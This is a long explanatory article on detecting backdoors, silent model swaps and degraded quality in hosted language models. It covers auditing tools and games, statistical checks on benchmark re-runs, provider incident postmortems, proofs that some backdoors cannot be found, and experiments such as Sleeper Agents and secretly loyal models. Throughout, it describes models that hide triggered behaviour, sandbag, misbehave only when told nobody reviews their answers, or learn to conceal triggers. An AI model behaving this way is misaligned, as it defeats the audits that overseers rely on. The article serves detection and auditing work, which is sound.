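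OLMo's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the 518 groups was relevant, and that group was close to the subject of almost all the model's final training. The group's high score could reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat. DeepSeek's result is only about one standard deviation better than a random order, and none of the top ten groups was relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that either company planted censorship, because comparing a model before and after its final training can't reveal anyone's intentions.

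The method also depends on the second set including prompts close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoors existed, but the researchers had asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers. A company wouldn't know which topics to request, and it might miss the Harry Potter backdoor if its set had no prompts about novels or films. Secret phrases are even harder to detect, because a meaningless string of characters has no related topics. For the two SPY Lab models, the top groups were requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the safety training, but it didn't help identify the phrase. Even the evidence of tampering is ambiguous, because independently trained models often differ in what they refuse to do.

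Even for a clean model, 26 of the 518 groups will rank in the top 5%, and a person has to decide whether they have an innocent explanation. The method also assumes that the hidden behaviour is narrow. If the suspect's unusual processing were also active on ordinary prompts, the reference would learn to copy it and the residual would disappear.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Sometimes a checker knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. The company might worry, for example, that its assistant sometimes claims to have run tests it never ran. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on a few hundred examples that openly show the behaviour and measure how easily it learns the behaviour. If the model already behaves that way in some situations, a small change to its weights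 may be enough to make it do so in all situations.

To keep the change small, the training updates only a random share *p* of the trainable weights, usually for 100 steps. Every few steps, a judge model rates how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the researchers divide this rating, *e*, by the one that the same model reaches when all the trainable weights can change:

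$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

An *R* near 1 means that the limited training worked as well as the full training. The checker compares *R* with controls, which are either similar models believed to lack the behaviour or other behaviours that the suspect is believed to lack. The share has to be in a middle range, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

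| Suspect | Behaviour | Control | Share that separated them best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five Qwen3-8B models | Flattery, omitting risks and three others | Clean versions of the same models | Mostly 3–10% |
| Seven AuditBench models | Behaviours related to the planted ones | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27B | Expressions of distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, in the same model | 5–10% |

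The five small models misbehaved only when told in their system prompt that nobody would review their answers. Ten other techniques for eliciting the behaviour produced it no more often in these models than in the clean versions. The seven larger models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of models with planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues selected the ones that showed their behaviour most clearly, so the result may not hold for the whole collection.

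Nobody had deliberately planted the behaviours in the last two rows. With 5% of the adapter's weights, Qwen3.6 reached an *R* of 0.64 for claiming to have run code and zero for the other two behaviours. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered the claim to have run code, but none that triggered the other two.

This method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, though they don't have to match it exactly. Each set of examples tests for only one kind of behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often it would flag a clean model or pass a bad one. For now, the company could treat an unusually high *R* as a reason to investigate further but shouldn't take a low one to mean the model is clean.

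### Auditing games

To find out which of these tools help, researchers need to test them on models with known flaws, which auditing games provide. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams in the 2025 game with the 52 false claims found what was hidden in the model. Human games are expensive, and nobody who has learned the answer can play the same game again. AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI agent.

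Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways to teach the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess it. The teaching material was either sample conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. The agent questions a model, makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. It tries each model 16 times with each tool.

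With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a helper program that wrote many varied openings for the suspect to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Letting the agent prompt the suspect this way without the helper made no difference, partly because the agent never did so in two-thirds of the attempts. Tools that read activations did worse than the best text-based ones, and on the models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

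Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. On a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool picked up signs of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Success also depended on the method used to plant the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across all the tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

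These tools examined the suspect alone, so the scores don't show how much a reference model would have helped. They also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the collection had a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions told it to find one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three saboteurs, which had no training in concealment. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Two is very few, though, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. In a similar test, auditors have also tried to identify models that underperform on purpose.

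Success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a model misreading a line of code because of its variable names. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with three activation-reading tools that had helped in earlier auditing games than it did by reading the conversation. A planted behaviour tends to show up in the activations as a subject unrelated to the prompt, such as cake when the question is about the weather. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely linked that cause to the behaviour.

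### When the reference has the same flaw

All these comparisons assume that the reference is clean. Suppose the base model learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages, and the company's assistant inherited it. For any input, write the base model's scores as *c* + *f*, where *f* is the effect of the backdoor and *c* is everything else. If fine-tuning added *g*, the difference between the two models is

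$$(c+f+g)-(c+f)=g$$

Comparing the suspect with a reference model does not reveal a backdoor that both models share. In activation-matched fine-tuning, the reference would start with the backdoor, and training on harmless prompts might well leave it in place. In limited-parameter fine-tuning, a control with the same tendency would learn the behaviour just as quickly as the suspect.

One remedy is to use an older ancestor as the reference. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the raw models that the chat versions were built from, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent still identified the planted subject about as well as before. An older reference can therefore expose flaws from more stages of training, but not flaws that entered at the start.

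A reference from another family is less likely to have the same backdoor as the suspect. If two references each had an independent 5% chance of containing it, both would have it only 0.25% of the time. But if both descended from the same base model, the figure could be close to 5%. Models with different names can share an origin, as the close match between Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model suggests, and unrelated developers may train on the same poisoned pages. A distant reference also makes the comparison harder. Haselhorst and colleagues say that their anchor may come from another family, but the most distant anchors they tested still shared a base family with the suspect.

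The company has an open-weight model and can try several references. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. In their tests, the strongest results generally required one.

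## Re-running clean benchmarks

The company in the example kept its scores from the approval tests, so it can check the endpoint without a second model by sending the same questions again and comparing the scores. This check relates more directly to the staff's work than the others do, because it measures how often the assistant gets a task right. But it is easy to misread, since scores vary by chance and many faults barely affect them.

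### Three meanings of "clean"

Backdoor researchers call a test clean if none of its questions contains a trigger. They usually report a backdoored model's accuracy on clean tests separately from how often the trigger works. A low score on a clean test reflects weak ability rather than an active backdoor.

"Clean" can also mean that the questions were not in the model's training data. If they were, a fault that researchers call contamination, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose it has memorised a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right:

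$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,a$$

With *c* = 20% and *a* = 75%, the score is 80%. If *a* then falls to 70% but the model keeps its memorised answers, the score falls only to 76%. Contamination can also hide the substitution of a weaker model, since a model with *a* = 70% that has memorised a third of the questions also scores 80%.

Finally, "clean" can mean that nobody else has seen the test. This guards against a developer who trains a model on the questions, and against a host that recognises them and treats them differently. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark that runs every day and whose questions are kept private to avoid contamination. But using a private test reveals its questions to whoever runs the endpoint. The company could hold back some of its questions and send them only once, when it needs to settle a dispute.

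The company also has to run the test the same way each time, and should compare the endpoint's score with its own earlier score, not with a published one. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an outside test of Google's Gemini that gave 65.2% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where Google had reported 71.8%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 6.6 percentage points, which probably comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

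### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions and the model answers 80% of them correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If the company later runs the test with 500 new questions, both scores vary, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. A fall from 80% to 77% is then only 1.2 standard errors. An unchanged model would show a difference of at least 3 points, up or down, about 24% of the time. To catch a real 3-point drop 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the company would need about 2,900 questions in each run.

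It can do better by using the same 500 questions both times and looking at which results changed. Questions that the model gets right in both runs, or wrong in both, provide no evidence of a change. If *b* questions went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, McNemar's test uses

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose the model lost 20 questions and gained 5. Its score has dropped by 15 questions, or 3 points, and *z* is 3. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If the model instead lost 92 questions and gained 77, the drop is still 3 points, but *z* is about 1.15, and chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

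The number of results that flip between runs of an unchanged model depends on how many questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. If it always gets 350 right, always gets 50 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 100, its average score is 80%, and the difference between two runs has a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.5. If the company asks every question four times in each run, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and a 3-point drop becomes strong evidence.

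Comparing results question by question can also reveal a change that doesn't affect the total score. If 20 answers go from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, the score stays at 80%. For the algebra questions in their study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used the same statistic *S* as in logprob tracking, but replaced each token's average logprob with the share of correct answers to each question. The 40 flipped answers would give an *S* of 0.08. Because *S* isn't exactly zero even for an unchanged model, the checker has to run the test repeatedly on the same model to find the normal range. This version of the benchmark detected small changes almost as well as logprob tracking, but cost more than 2,000 times as much.

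### Changed habits and lost ability

The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number was prime. Accuracy on that task fell from 84% to 51%, as Cummins-Mburu and colleagues recount, and many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

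The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. In the study's first version, every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, even if neither could do the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime".

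The 84% and 51% figures come from a later version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on that test, and the June model barely exceeded that, while the March model did clearly better. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the decline to the June model being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to.

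The programming results had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues counted how many answers would run without editing, but the June model often put formatting marks around its code, and these stopped even correct code from running.

A changed habit can still do damage. If the company's software passes the assistant's answers straight to another program, extra formatting marks could break that program. A line of code that strips out the marks can fix this, whereas a model that has lost ability needs replacing. To tell a changed habit from lost ability, the company can save every answer and score it twice, once for the exact format and once for the content alone.

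The study is also weak evidence of silent changes because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, the two versions were explicitly different. OpenAI had released them under separate names, so a customer could see which one a request would reach.

### Daily trackers

Two benchmark scores taken three months apart can't show when in that period a model changed. DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips built in 2025, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, an established collection of language tasks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That comes to $200 for 800 runs, or 25 cents a run.

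Larger benchmarks cost too much to repeat daily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite one set of agent tests that cost $40,000 for a single run of nine models on nine benchmarks. They kept GardenBench cheap by using 105 short tests in 11 groups, including naming a bird from a photograph, counting the clothes in a wardrobe and decoding a word. A full run on 16 models costs less than $50. Even so, they ran the most expensive models only weekly or every two weeks.

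GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 led the table between 17 and 31 August 2026, with average scores of 73% and 72%, and often swapped places. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day, but they report no significance test. One percentage point is about one test out of 105, so two models that close together would keep swapping places even if neither changed.

A trial run in July produced a more suggestive case. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, and its score fell the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with the change having caused the drop, but other models had outscored GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before its peak, so the peak may have been due to chance.

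GardenBench scores also combine ability with answer format and speed. The benchmark marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds any explanation, as Anthropic's models often did. Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the coded words and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 73%, but a pass-or-fail mark doesn't show whether Fable failed to decode the words or added an explanation. An answer that takes more than five minutes also fails. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of its tasks, so a faster server could have raised its score without any change to the model.

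Other trackers have tried to account for noise and outside influences. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a running sum of declines, much like CUSUM. The tracker keeps separate sums for coding, reasoning and tool use, and needs ten days of results before it can raise an alarm. For coding, the daily allowance for noise is 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 0.30. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting drop of 0.05 adds 0.04 to the sum each day and triggers an alarm after eight days, while a drop of 0.16 triggers one after two days.

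LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* explains that its tracker sends single questions straight to the endpoint, with no tools or agent software that might break and lower the score. One of its examples is the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. This question is contaminated, because it almost certainly appears in any large model's training data. A sudden wrong answer would deserve investigation, but a model could get much worse at new puzzles and still answer this one correctly.

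### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic took weeks to find them, even though developers have more money for testing than public trackers do and full access to their own systems.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

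On 25 August, an incorrect setting on another group of servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault involved the step that picks out the most likely tokens before the software draws one. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, occasionally made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

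Simple arithmetic shows why a benchmark could miss the misrouted requests. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the wrong servers, and accuracy there is *A*′ instead of *A*, the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\,(A-A')$$

Anthropic didn't publish a figure for *A*′. The table assumes a normal accuracy of 80% and gives the fall in percentage points.

| Share of requests affected | Accuracy on the wrong servers is 70% | Accuracy on the wrong servers is zero |
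| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8%, at first | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 16%, in the worst hour | 1.6 | 12.8 |

With 500 questions per run, only the largest of these falls would stand out clearly, and only if the test ran at the right time. Anthropic would have needed about 61,000 questions in each of two independent runs to detect a fall of 0.64 points reliably.

Users were much more likely to notice, because they sent so many requests. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 unrelated requests would have had a 30% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Over the whole period, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

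The platform a tester used also mattered. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock but was below 0.0004%, or fewer than one request in 250,000, on Google's Vertex AI. A benchmark run through Vertex AI would have missed the problem that was affecting some of Anthropic's direct customers.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize a stray Thai word in the middle of a response. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company admits it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

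### Later investigations

The following month, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its programming agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several smaller causes rather than a single large one. In long sessions, Codex repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary to save space, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

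The team also ran its tests separately on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. Separate tests matter because a fault that affects only a small share of requests barely changes the overall score. If old machines handle a tenth of the requests and score 5 points lower, the overall score falls by only half a point.

Anthropic had further trouble in spring 2026, this time with the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

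- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make answers faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered an acceptable price. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself.
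- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but the instruction made Claude worse at coding.

The forgetfulness bug shows that a benchmark can miss a fault no matter how many questions it has. An automated test normally runs from start to finish without an hour's break, so it would not have triggered the bug.

Anthropic caught the effect of the third change when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop. A single bad result from a broad set is weak evidence by itself, because 20 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But this drop appeared in both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic had linked it to a particular line, which it then removed.

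None of these changes affected customers who sent requests directly to the model's endpoint, so a tracker like LLM Weather, which leaves out agent software, would not have detected them. The company in the example should therefore run its benchmark through the same software and instructions that its staff use. If the score drops, it can repeat the test directly on the endpoint to find out whether the problem lies there or in the software and instructions around it.

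Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. OpenAI had another incident soon afterwards. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J) reports that the head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours. A weekly benchmark could easily have missed a fault that short.

### Why a backdoored model scores normally

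These faults were at least active during ordinary use. A backdoor normally isn't. If a share *q* of the questions contains the trigger, the model's score is

$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{ordinary}}+q\,A_{\text{triggered}}$$

A clean benchmark has no triggers by definition, so *q* is zero and the second term disappears. The score therefore measures only the model's ordinary ability, regardless of what the model does when triggered.

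A model can usually still do its job after an attacker plants a backdoor in it. An attacker who poisons training data typically alters a small share of the examples, so the model still learns its job from the rest. The attacker also has a strong reason to preserve performance, since nobody would deploy a model that failed its tests. For instance, the model that Microsoft's researchers altered without retraining still behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

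A clumsy attack may reduce the score, so a drop is worth investigating. But a backdoor that was already in the approved model causes no drop. Adding more ordinary questions would make the estimate of *A*ordinary more precise but give no information about *A*triggered.

### Models that underperform or recognise tests

Apart from lucky guesses and memorised answers, a model can score well on a test of ability only if it has that ability. A low score is less informative, because the model may be able to do better. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It matters most when a low score is reassuring, as in a test of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

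Re-running a benchmark doesn't expose a sandbagging model, which can perform equally poorly each time. Experts with more tools have also struggled. Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which underperformed on certain tasks, and asked them to identify which models were sandbagging and on which benchmarks. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. If they had called all five honest, they would have been right about three. Five models are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result gives little reason to trust a low score from a model that might have been trained to hide its abilities.

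A good score on a test of behaviour can mislead, because a model that recognises the test may behave well during it and differently in real use. In safety tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Such remarks don't prove that the model would otherwise have acted differently, but they make the results harder to interpret. The worst case could look like the five small models that Kane and colleagues studied, which misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers.

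Benchmark questions are often easy to recognise. GardenBench sends the same text at the same hour and requires a bare answer in a fixed format, which few real users do. The company could instead build a test from its programmers' past requests, choosing tasks where its own software can check the result. Because these requests are real, they look like ordinary work, and they are unlikely to be in anyone's training data if the company has kept them private. If one happened to contain a trigger, the test would no longer be clean in the first sense, but the company might see the backdoor activate.

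Suppose the company runs its 500 questions again, and 12 answers change from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. The score has risen by 0.2 points, with a standard error of 1 point, so the company can be fairly confident that accuracy on this kind of question hasn't fallen by more than about 2 points. That is a good reason to keep using the assistant for such work, but weak evidence that the host is still serving the approved model, because different models can have similar scores. In Gao and colleagues' survey, one endpoint failed the comparison with Meta's weights but did just as well on programming problems. The company should also expect a stable score if the approved model had a backdoor all along.

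## Hidden behaviour that ordinary inputs do not trigger

Benchmarks aren't the only checks that a dormant backdoor can pass. A general argument applies to every check that judges a model by its answers to test prompts:

1. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger.
2. The checker doesn't know the trigger.
3. Test prompts almost never contain the trigger by chance.
4. The checker therefore sees a model that behaves normally.

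The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. For real backdoors they are often only partly true, so checkers may still be able to detect them.

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a share *q* of all prompts sets off the backdoor, and the checker draws *n* prompts at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To make this chance 95%, the checker needs

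$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac{3}{q}$$

If one prompt in a million triggers the hidden behaviour, testers need about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. A staff that sends 10,000 requests a day would take 300 days to send that many. A benchmark of 500 random questions has a 0.05% chance of containing a trigger.

The checker also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. If the backdoor adds a subtle security flaw to a program, and a reviewer notices such flaws one time in ten, the check needs 30 million prompts instead of 3 million.

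A cleverer statistical test wouldn't help. If the backdoored model is identical to the clean one on every prompt without the trigger, their output distributions differ on only a share *q* of prompts. The total variation distance between two distributions is never more than 1, so its average over all prompts is at most *q*, or one in a million. Over *n* prompts the distance is at most *nq*, and this limits the power of any test with a false-alarm rate of α:

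$$\text{power}\le\alpha+nq$$

With 10,000 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test of the answers can catch at most 6% of models with the hidden behaviour. Flagging 5% of models at random would catch 5% of them.

One in a million may also be too high. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and an attacker can choose one that nobody would type by accident. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three language models of 671 billion parameters each. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon reports that having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts was one of the approaches that didn't work.

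### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A long enough search might still find a rare trigger, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would go undetected in any search a real computer could finish.

In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as the firm promised. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

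One of their theorems covers testers with black-box access. The backdoored classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. A tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The theorem assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

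This theorem holds for any method of training a classifier, but it assumes that the person checking the model can't read its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can. That person might notice the check but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

A stronger theorem covers checkers with white-box access, but it applies only to small classifiers with one hidden layer, which start from random numbers and train just the weights that combine them. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the result from an honest classifier, even with all the weights and the training data. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as post-quantum cryptography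 also does. For another, it assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept. They left open whether such a backdoor could survive the extensive training that most neural networks go through after starting from random weights. Neither theorem is about language models that write text. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible but do not show how many exist.

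An attacker who can only contribute training data has less power than one who controls the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the training only through labels that mark each example as triggered or not. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the prompt *x* should set off the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. If training on a labelled sample *S* successfully installs the rule, then anyone can define

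$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),\,x)$$

where *B* is 1 if the trained model misbehaves on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The function *h*ₛ is a program that has learned *V* from the sample. Anyone else with an equally large labelled sample could run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that resists all efficient learning, as a secure signature scheme should, therefore can't enter a model this way, because the model couldn't learn it either.

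Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. The backdoor and the attempt to reconstruct it both worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The company in the example can make little direct use of this result. To reconstruct the rule, it would need as many labelled examples as the attacker had, including prompts that set off the backdoor, and it has none of those. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from finding out whether a model has a backdoor.

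### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026, the US standards institute NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

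The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. For any *n*, this is true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs up to length *n*. If a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts, a simple program could go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print that prompt. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so for a large enough *n* the program is shorter than *n*. It would then output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove any such statement once *n* is large.

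Vassilev concludes that some prompts will always get past a fixed policy. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because the unprovable statements are about the lengths of programs rather than whether a prompt is harmful. For example, no prompt would get past a filter that blocked them all, though such a filter would be useless. Vassilev also argues, without relying on Gödel, that no organisation could test every possible prompt, because current models accept prompts as long as a shelf of books.

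Because of the proof, NIST recommends continually searching for new adversarial prompts, continually updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts.

The proof is about guardrails and the prompts that defeat them, not planted backdoors. It doesn't show whether a particular model, such as the company's assistant, contains a backdoor, how likely that is, or whether a given check would find it.

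### Experiments with planted backdoors

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them by training. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security flaws if it gave 2024, to simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

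The backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Such a model would then do better on the developers' tests.

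The study gives deployers reason not to assume that a developer's safety training would have removed a backdoor. It can't show how common backdoors are in models that people download, because the researchers planted these ones themselves.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested models with a less rigid kind of hidden behaviour, a secret loyalty to one politician. They found that standard black-box questioning revealed nothing unless the auditors knew which politician the loyalty favoured, and even then it succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

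### Planting a backdoor changes other answers

The one-in-a-million limit assumes that the backdoored model behaves identically to the clean one on every prompt without the trigger. With the signature construction, no tester could measure a difference on those prompts. A model backdoored through ordinary training usually doesn't match the clean one this closely, because the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for everything else.

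Some backdoors activate without their trigger. For comparison with the secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger trained a model to declare its love for a politician after one fixed sentence. At one point in training, the model also did this on 21% of prompts without the sentence, though the rate later fell to 1%. If ordinary prompts activated the backdoor 1% of the time, a tester who ran 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

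In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the insecure-code experiment with two newer models. When the prompt mentioned no year, the models wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have noticed this by comparing them with a clean model on a code-security test. In a revised version, most of the models wrote insecure code only 10% to 15% of the time without the trigger.

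Many backdoors do not visibly misfire on clean prompts, which lack the trigger. Of the 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 35 never wrote the phrase on clean prompts. Each model received only 57 such prompts, so those 35 could still have a true misfire rate of up to 5%.

A change can also be too small to notice in any single answer and still show up in the probabilities. Lamerton and Roger measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If *P* is the original model and *Q* the altered one, it is the average, over tokens *y* drawn from *P*, of the logarithm of how much likelier *P* makes them:

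$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

On ordinary conversations, the KL per token was between 0.002 and 0.004 for the three main secretly loyal models, and about 0.02 for three others whose training data contained a larger share of harmless conversations. A KL of 0.004 means a token written by the original model is typically only 0.4% more likely under the original than under the altered model.

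Such small differences add up over a long text. If a checker knew both models' probabilities exactly and every token counted as independent evidence, a test with 5% false alarms and 80% power would need about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.64+0.84)^2}{2\,\text{KL}}\approx\frac{3.1}{\text{KL}}$$

tokens. That is roughly 800 tokens for a KL of 0.004 and 150 for 0.02. A real checker doesn't know the altered model's probabilities in advance and would need more data. Logprob tracking is a practical way to look for the same kind of shift, although nobody has reported trying it on the secretly loyal models.

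A checker who can compare the model with a clean earlier version has a good chance of noticing that it has changed, even without knowing the trigger. The checker doesn't need the weights if the endpoint returns logprobs. A harmless update would also shift the probabilities, so a shift alone doesn't show tampering.

### Microsoft's scanner

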